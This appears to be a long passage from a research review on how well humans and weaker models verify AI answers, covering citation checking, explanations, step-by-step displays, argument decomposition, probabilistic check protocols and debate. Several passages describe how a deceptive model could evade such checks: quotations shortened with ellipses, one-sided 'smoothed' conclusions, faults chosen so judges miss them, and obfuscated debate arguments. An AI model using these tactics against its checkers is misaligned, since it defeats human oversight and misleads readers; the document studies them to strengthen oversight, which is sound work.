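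Participants checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any, though 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. They checked by hovering over a citation's number to see the web address. The address could show that a website was irrelevant, but not whether a relevant page supported the answer. Participants who looked at a random citation did not trust later answers any less.

In many everyday conversations, a chatbot's answer may include no link to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, focusing on the 368,644 in which a user replied to an answer containing a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot invoked an authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of these answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%.

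The real gap is probably smaller. In a small audit, only two-thirds of the answers the software flagged as invoking an authority did so, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The collections have also lost some links. In Perplexity's records, 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source.

Biswas and Lin's records don't show whether anyone clicked a link, but they do show that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 29% of the replies. So readers do care about accuracy, although asking the same chatbot for confirmation is a weak check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found more checking than the click rates suggest. Only 13% of its participants consulted nothing during the task. Participants most often used websites that the chatbot hadn't linked to, and it was most common to use the chatbot's own links for none of the questions.

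Low click rates limit how much citations can improve soundness, because readers who don't open a citation can't see that it fails to support a false statement. Other experiments have tested the separate question of whether people judge answers more accurately when they have sources.

### What opening the link can reveal

A citation can satisfy the format and still mislead in several ways. Each example below is a citation for the false claim that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1935.

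| Problem | Example | Can a non-expert detect it by opening the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The page is relevant but doesn't support the statement | A history of the tower that doesn't mention its record | Usually, if she reads enough of the page |
| The quotation lacks its context | "The tower was the world's tallest structure", from a sentence that begins "Until 1930" | Usually, if the missing context is close by |
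| The selection is one-sided | Accurate pages about the tower's height and fame, but none about the taller Chrysler Building | Rarely |
| The source is poor | A souvenir shop's website that dates the end of the record to 1940 | Sometimes |

Finding the first problem takes more patience than expertise when the statement is a simple fact. Partial support is harder to notice because the checker may stop reading once she finds a familiar name or date. She has to compare every part of the statement with the page, including words such as "first", "only" and "until".

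Quotations can lose their context by accident. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4% of the snippets that AI-Q's searcher copied from web pages, and 6% of MS-Agent's, were missing something needed to understand them correctly. A deceptive model could leave out such context and still pass an automated test for genuine quotations. The test that Zhang and colleagues used accepts an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. A rule like that could let a model shorten "The tower was no longer the world's tallest structure in 1935" to "The tower was … the world's tallest structure in 1935".

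A checker who sees the full sentence will catch that trick, but the missing context may be many pages away. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that favored one method of generating images over another. One of its sources was a paper on a model called Emu3, which beat a rival, SDXL, when people compared their images. A table in the same paper showed that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test. An accurate quotation of the first result would support the report's conclusion, and a reader who opened the link at that passage would have no reason to look for the table.

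One-sided selection is the hardest problem to detect because each citation may be good. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked leading questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Depending on the system, 55% to 95% of the research agents' answers contained no statement for the other side. GPT-5's research mode sometimes gave answers supporting whichever side the question favored. The wording of the questions encouraged one-sided answers, but a person who already leans one way may well ask similar questions.

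Singha Roy and colleagues measured a subtler version, which they call smoothing, where a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One AI agent searched a report's cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For one of their four sets of questions, the table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading.

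| System | Materially misleading conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

These rates may be too high. A human reviewer who scored 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, and two reviewers gave a conclusion exactly the same score only 58% of the time. Still, the differences between systems are probably too large to be all noise.

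The evidence against these conclusions came from documents that the reports cited, so a reader could find it by opening the links, but the documents cited by a Claude Sonnet 5 report came to about 324,000 tokens, or very roughly 240,000 words. The strong model can do this reading more easily. When the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to match its conclusions to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Luna's fell from 29% to 12%. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less.

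Following the report's links won't lead a checker to evidence the report doesn't cite. To find it, she has to run her own search, as many participants in *The Decision to Verify* did.

Non-experts can partly judge the quality of a source, for example by seeing that a page is a personal blog or is ten years old. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references from the nine chat systems for timeliness, relevance, authority, accuracy and objectivity. Average scores ranged from 11.7 out of 20 for Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.5 for ChatGPT and Claude, so readers will encounter weak sources fairly often.

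Reputable sources can also be wrong, and their errors are harder to spot. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, opened no page and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, so the article was out of date. A reader who opened the link would have found support for the false answer, with at most an old date as a sign that it was wrong.

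## How well people find errors in explanations and displayed steps

Citations help only readers who check them, and most readers don't. In several experiments, researchers therefore showed people the support for an answer and measured how often they judged the answer correctly. The share of answers shown that were wrong ranged from about a fifth in one experiment to nine tenths in another, so accuracy scores are not directly comparable across experiments.

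### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool others. One of the five groups of workers got no help. The other groups got either ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, both of these, or two explanations that argued opposite sides.

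People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs, so the explanation looks better overall. But ChatGPT's own verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and the results differ between the claims it got right and those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Average of the two |
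|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 65% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |

People who read a wrong explanation accepted its verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Each figure in the third column comes from 16 people and roughly 70 judgments, so the smaller differences there are unreliable, but the drop to 35% is large.

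These readers would have scored 78% if they had accepted every verdict, four points more than they scored using their own judgment. They rejected some wrong verdicts but more correct ones.

When people caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, New York. People who accepted wrong explanations often said that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the Wikipedia passages.

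Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but made them less accurate when its single verdict would have been right. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, the supporting explanation repeated that ranking and the refuting one put him fifth. A reader without a source can't tell which number is invented. In 27% of the reasons people gave, they noticed that both explanations reached the same answer. This happened when ChatGPT failed to argue the side it was given. Readers wouldn't have that clue with a model that argues better for false claims.

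### Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 308 American adults each got eight factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

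| Theta's response included | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations improved completeness by 11 points but worsened soundness by about 5. Links improved both. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the links undid most of the links' benefit. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question when they saw only the answer, compared with 28% when they also saw an explanation.

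Even in the best condition, links alone, overall accuracy works out to 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the accuracy levels.

Participants clicked a link about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, which is more worrying because the linked pages were generally accurate.

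Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the answer to whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population was yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants still accepted these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's text, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

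### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 non-experts eight AI fact-checks, half of them wrong, with two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Participants could use the AI's verdict or "do more research". They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

Over-reliance was far lower here than in the experiment with Theta, possibly in part because participants had easy access to the evidence. Almost two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. But the option to do more research also let doubtful participants avoid committing, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. We can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

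The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants used 39% of the wrong verdicts when an explanation justified the verdict, 32% when it described why the AI was uncertain, and 36% when there was no real explanation. Explanations did reduce how much participants read. Without a real explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw the two types of explanation.

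Participants also relied on weak clues. Warren and colleagues balanced the AI's stated certainty so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones, but participants still followed high-certainty verdicts more often than low-certainty ones (63% versus 47%). Because the documents didn't name their sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability.

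### Displaying the steps of a solution

The explanations in these experiments were mostly ordinary prose. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a more structured display helps people find errors. They analyzed results from 125 students at two American universities, who each checked ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained an inserted error, each of a different type, and one was correct. Each student used one of four displays:

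- plain step-by-step text
- interactive text, which shows one step at a time
- a code-like display, in which each step is a line that updates named quantities
- a graph, which connects the quantities with arrows to show how each one is calculated

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
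| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays beat plain text by a statistically significant margin, both for judging solutions and for finding the faulty step. No two displays differed significantly in time.

The first column can mislead because it combines catching errors with accepting the correct solution. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Depending on how often students rejected the correct solution, the plain-text group caught between 71% and 82% of the errors and the graph group caught between 84% and 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph group caught more errors. But each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgments per display, too few to tell whether the graph also made people reject more correct work.

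The second column is stronger evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would rarely identify the faulty one.

The evidence that the graph's structure produced the gain is weaker. All three interactive displays put the problem next to the solution, summarized its key numbers and gave each quantity its own color. The interactive text had these features without a graph or code, and it scored 7 points above plain text, compared with 12 for the graph. The differences among the three interactive displays weren't significant. Zhou and colleagues would have had to test a graph without the summary and colors, or plain text with them, to separate the effects.

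Differences between displays were not significant for any single type of error, though the interactive displays usually scored higher. With only about 31 judgments per error type and display, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The paper also reports exactly the same test result for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three.

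### Why omissions are hard to see

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared types of error directly and included many more explanations without errors. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's step-by-step explanation of whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and changed others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

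The table shows how often people answered yes. A verdict counts as right if it matches the dataset's label, which for moral questions reflects the annotators' opinions.

| Change to the explanation | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

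Wrong verdicts seem to have made people more willing to report errors, but not much better at finding them. People reported errors much more often when the verdict was wrong, but false alarms rose too. For contradictions, the gap between real detections and false alarms was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 points with a right verdict to 21 with a wrong one.

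An omission is hard to detect because nothing on the page shows it. A reader can compare two conflicting sentences, or compare an invented detail with the picture, but to notice a missing step she has to work out what the argument needs, and she may supply the step herself without realizing it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed an omission but thought the missing step too obvious to mention. If so, the 39% partly reflects reasonable disagreement about what an explanation has to include.

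Participants were also most likely to miss an error and still trust the result when the error was an omission. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and also strongly agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13% for invented details.

Confident wording seemed to make errors harder to notice. People reported errors in 50% of explanations with hedged wording and 41% of those with confident wording. These averages appear to include the unaltered explanations, so some of the difference may come from fewer false alarms.

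Model checkers had the same weakness. Six models caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. The instructions made a large difference to omissions:

| Instruction to the model | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for the three listed types of error | 79% | 20% |
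| Look especially for omissions | 90% | 50% |

The list of error types more than doubled detection without increasing false alarms. The human participants were asked only the general question, so a similar checklist might help people too, but nobody has tested this on these explanations.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one explanation in ten contains a contradiction and people perform as they did in this experiment. Out of 1,000 explanations, they would flag 69 of the 100 faulty ones and about 140 of the 900 sound ones, so two thirds of their flags would be mistaken. If the errors were omissions instead, more than three quarters of their flags would be mistaken.

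These omissions were also easier to spot in one respect than the ones that matter most for factual claims. The researchers removed steps from complete explanations, and a reader could often restore the missing step from the picture or description. By contrast, the argument that the Eiffel Tower was "probably still the tallest" in 1935 leaves out a building that appears nowhere on the page.

### Automatic warnings

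*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks each step of the long reasoning that models produce before answering and warns the reader about doubtful ones. It searches the web for evidence about factual statements, translates logical steps into formal logic and uses a solver to test whether each follows from its premises. Any unstated assumption can trigger a warning, so the tool checks for the kind of gap that people miss.

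On 13 samples containing 1,171 checkable sentences, the tool caught 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. When asked directly whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were correct. Chen and colleagues argue that missed errors are worse than false alarms because dismissing a warning takes less work than searching a long text, but this assumes the reader can tell which warnings are false.

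In the human evaluation, sixteen people used the tool on two examples and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the evaluation didn't measure whether they judged answers more accurately than people reading plain text. Some of what they noticed was useful. For example, one participant saw that the model had first qualified a baseball statistic with "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established.

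Several participants found the display too complicated. One said that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". One of the two examples had 97 steps, while the graphs in the mathematics experiment had at most seven, so the success of those graphs may not carry over to reasoning of this length.

### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and they propose this as the reason so many explanations fail. Their example is an AI that claims a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If it draws the route, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much faster than solving the maze. If it only describes which parts of the maze influenced its answer, the person still has to solve the maze.

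Their standard of success is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They classified 29 comparisons from earlier studies.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Comparisons | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, showing the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation also worked. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and two of the five successes involved a conversation with the AI. A fairer test would classify the explanations before the experiment.

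The later experiments are mostly consistent with the idea that people find errors better when they can check what they're shown. ChatGPT's explanations gave readers little they could verify, and people who read them did worse than ChatGPT alone. With Theta, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links helped them tell the two apart. The mathematics displays made the same steps easier to trace, and people found more errors.

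But people can misjudge claims even when they have the evidence to check them. The Wikipedia paragraphs contained everything needed to judge 81.5% of the claims, yet people who read them scored 73%, below ChatGPT's 78%. Checking was slow because they had to search almost 1,900 words for each claim. This doesn't refute the argument, since verifiability can be necessary without being sufficient, but it does mean that the time and effort of checking matter as much as whether checking is possible.

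The checker's ability also matters, and an explanation is most useful to someone who can follow it but couldn't easily have solved the problem. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's solution, a gap of about four judgments, so the solutions had essentially no effect. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part, and most could apparently check the answers without help. Small models that had to judge without working anything out improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the solutions.

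Right and wrong answers can also differ in how easily people can check them. A valid route proves that a maze can be solved, but an invalid route leaves open whether another one works. Fok and Weld suggest a harder variant with three exits, where the AI names the one with the shortest route. They predict that drawing that route alone won't help, because the person also needs to see the routes to the other two exits. Similarly, a reader checking a claim that the Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in some year also needs evidence about other tall structures.

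Microsoft's design advice, *Verification-focused explanations*, recommends such explanations for visual puzzles and factual questions. But it warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with actual users.

But accepting a wrong answer isn't always a bad decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should accept the AI's answer, even though a study would count this as over-reliance whenever the AI was wrong. The same reasoning applies to the people who would have scored higher by accepting all of ChatGPT's verdicts. But someone who accepts everything catches no errors, and will do badly if the model becomes less reliable or starts to deceive them.

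### From mathematics to factual claims

Zhou and colleagues expect their displays to help people check AI reasoning in other areas, such as medical diagnosis. That is plausible for some errors, but the students had an unusual advantage with the mathematics problems. Each problem stated every number they needed, and they could have solved it themselves.

Fok and Weld borrow four conditions from research on how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer: (1) the group shares a system of terms and rules, (2) it has enough information, (3) the other members know enough to recognize a correct solution, and (4) the member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Grade-school mathematics easily meets the first three for university students. A factual claim often fails the second, because the information isn't on the page, and the third, because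 a non-expert may not recognize a wrong date or a missing alternative. If the strong model is deceptive, the fourth fails too.

Drawing the entailment tree for the false claim about 1935 as a graph with colored quantities would make it easy to see that the conclusion depends on the date 1940, but would not show that this date is wrong. The graph would still be useful if readers then looked up that date instead of the others, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

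Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference when they rewrote explanations to make errors easier for model checkers to spot. In mathematics, pointing out where a solution disagreed with others from the same model helped. For factual questions, only information from an outside fact-check helped. Changing the style or adding expressions of confidence didn't help in either case.

Spotting contradictions is the ability most likely to carry over, because a reader needs no outside knowledge to see that 213 million isn't two thirds of 430 million. However, a deceptive model can avoid contradictions more easily than it can avoid being wrong. Some of the explanations in these experiments argued for false answers on request, including Theta's wrong ones, but nobody had trained the model that wrote them to get past a checker, as Kirchner and colleagues did in mathematics. Readers who accepted seven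 in ten of the self-contradictory answers would probably do worse against a model that had learned to be consistent.

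## Judging an argument one step at a time

Many people can split up a long argument so that each judges one step and nobody has to follow the whole. Whether this gives a reliable verdict on the claim depends on how their mistakes combine.

### One step per judge

The research organization Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then defended the claim with a small tree, in which quotations from the review supported subclaims, which in turn supported the main claim. A second expert added other quotations meant to undermine each step.

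Each judge saw one step without the rest of the tree and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, given the support shown. The analysis covered 49 trees with about four steps each, and 25 of the trees were arguments for false claims. Each step had at least four judges, and the average was 7.5 judges per step. A tree passed only if every step in it passed.

To get one verdict per step, Ought had to choose which rating to count and how high it had to be. The results depended heavily on these choices.

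| A step passes if | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its lowest rating is above about 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
| Its lower-quartile rating is above 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 or 9 of 25 |
| Its median rating is above 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 |

(In the second row, Ought's summary figures imply 8 and its error analysis lists 9.)

The first rule let through only one false claim, but this is weak evidence that it is useful, because Ought picked it after seeing which rule worked best on these trees. The other two rules gave 59% and 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They did poorly because different people gave the same step very different probabilities, and the average was usually above 50% even when the step's conclusion was false.

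The experiment also doesn't show that dividing an argument into more steps helps. With trees that had no subclaims, judges compared the main claim directly with quotations, and accuracy was 65% under the best rule for those trees, compared with 69% for the larger trees. Ought's staff wrote the claims to suit small trees, so other claims might be harder.

For eight of the nine false claims that passed under the second rule, judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only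 quotations as rebuttals.

True claims often failed instead because no short quotation could support them. For example, a review might convey its praise for a film only through two paragraphs of description.

### How mistakes combine

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps. As with a list of separate claims, she accepts a true claim only if she passes every part, which happens with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. Now suppose a false claim rests on one faulty step, and she catches such steps 80% of the time. The faulty step gets past her 20% of the time. (False alarms on the other nine steps would stop some of these claims anyway, leaving about 13%, but only by luck.)

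If she has time to check only three steps, chosen at random, the faulty one is among them 30% of the time. She catches it in 24% of cases overall, so 76% of false claims pass, again ignoring lucky false alarms. Having three independent judges vote on every step improves both rates but takes 30 judgments.

| Procedure | Judgments | True claims accepted | Faulty step caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, all ten steps | 10 | 60% | 80% |
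| One judge, three random steps | 3 | 86% | 24% |
| Three judges vote on all ten steps | 30 | 93% | 90% |

The last row assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every judge catches the same four faults out of five and misses the fifth. Each judge still has an 80% detection rate, but three judges voting together would also catch only 80%, as would three hundred. A model that has learned which faults people miss can use only those, and detection then falls to zero.

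Under Ought's lower-quartile rule, a false claim could pass only if roughly three quarters of the judges rated each of its steps above 50%.

Majority voting can lower the detection rate for faults that most people miss. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported 39% of omissions. Three independent voters who each did as well would catch only 34%, because at least two of them have to notice the omission. Rejecting a step when any of the three objects would raise detection to 77%. But if each voter also wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, only 21% of true claims with ten-step arguments would be accepted.

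### Checks with a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a series of fallible checks justifies accepting a claim, using the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim stays fixed throughout the review. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects it.

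The protocol needs two error bounds, which have to come from outside it:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly.

In the worst case, a check that she gets wrong always passes. The probability that a false claim passes a round is therefore at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q).

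The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/p. If the person is willing to accept a false claim with probability δ, the threshold is 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%.

The soundness theorem is that

P(accept, if the claim is false) ≤ δ,

whatever the model does. The evidence for a false claim behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. Someone who starts with $1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The rounds don't have to be independent, but *q* and *c* have to hold in every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

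The completeness theorem needs a third number, *a*, which is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, then

P(accept, if the claim is true) ≥ (a × c)^K,

when *a* and *c* are the same in every round.

The conference schedule shows how demanding these guarantees are. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements, one for each session's availability and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, which must not share a room or a speaker at the same time. The organizer draws one requirement at random per round. If the schedule breaks only one of them, she has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing it, so *q* is 0.99. If she does 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes to reach the threshold of 20. By then, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct schedule is 0.9^332, practically zero.

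Following her suspicions weakens the guarantee further, because only random draws have a known chance of finding a conflict. If she draws at random in one round out of five, she needs 1,663 passes. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

### When small checks beat one large check

Small checks work far better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. The checker can redo the whole multiplication, or she can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time, wherever the error is.

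They compared the two methods at the same total effort. The targets were to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets. Four would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones.

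Splitting a review into several checks leaves the person less effort for each one and gives a true claim more chances to fail. Several small checks work better than one large check only if each is enough easier to make up for both drawbacks. In this example, that depends on assumed numbers for how mental load affects accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed load of the full multiplication, the full multiplication also met both targets.

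In the simulations, which had no human participants, a second language model acted as the checker and chose its own challenges, so the theorems don't apply to the results. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted initial answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without requiring changes.

| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67% | 15% |
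| Humanity's Last Exam (harder expert questions) | 25% | 32% |

Haiku was a useful checker only on the first of the two sets. The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on the science questions, and Haiku accepted only 6% of those answers. The rate rose to 9% when they told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, but the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's ordinary mistakes, probably because the ordinary mistakes came on the hardest questions.

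### Where a bound could come from for a factual claim

In the schedule example, *q* comes from a complete list of requirements, and in the multiplication example it comes from algebra, but ordinary factual claims rarely have either.

Checking the claim that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure in 1935 would be like checking the schedule if the checker had a complete list of tall structures standing that year. She could pick structures from it at random and compare their heights. But the guarantee would fail if the list left out the Chrysler Building, and that the list is complete is itself a factual claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that confirming what a source contains doesn't help either if the source is wrong.

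Detection rates from experiments can't simply replace *q* or *c*, because they are averages over people and errors. The bounds must hold even when the model picks the error this particular checker is most likely to miss.

Spot checks are more promising when a conclusion can be wrong only if many of the facts behind it are wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* uses this property. Suppose only 39% of the 500 studies in a register found an effect, but a model claims that most did. To support that claim, the model has to misreport more than 10% of the studies. A checker who looks up 29 studies at random and makes no mistakes has a 95% chance of finding a false report, and 29 would still be enough if the register had 500 million studies. In the paper's test, where a simple image classifier supplied the answers, the checker looked up about 76 answers in computations that used as many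 as 67 million.

The method also returns the model to a saved state between questions, so it can't adjust its later answers to fit earlier ones. The method doesn't require any model to be honest. But it relies on a property that a chain of deductions lacks, since one false step is enough to make the conclusion wrong.

### Letting an opponent choose the step

A single faulty step can invalidate an argument, so the checker needs to know which step to examine. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second model to point it out. Two models argue for different answers, and a person judges between them. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on the disputed step. In the ten-step example, checking three random steps would detect the fault 24% of the time. If an opponent always pointed to the faulty step, checking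 that step alone would detect the fault 80% of the time.

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters or adviser could quote short passages from the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as both the adviser and the debaters.

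| Study | Accuracy after a single adviser | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The difference is about ten points each time, but the comparison favors debate. A real model is usually right more than half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make it artificially weak. Carro and colleagues' participants improved significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. But their percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

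Older results suggest that an opponent is most useful for bringing out evidence that the judge can't see, such as a passage deep in a long source. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human debaters and advisers, they found no difference between debate and a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debates in which the judge could see all the text the debaters had. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

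Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no method of combining model judgments produced a significant gain, even when the researchers added more judges. Shared blind spots among the models could explain this, although the experiment doesn't establish that they were the cause.

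### Faults that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often build arguments that both sides knew were wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault. It called these *obfuscated arguments*. An opponent cannot point to the faulty step in such an argument because it does not know which one it is.

They describe a recipe for making one. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then argues for two things:

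1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

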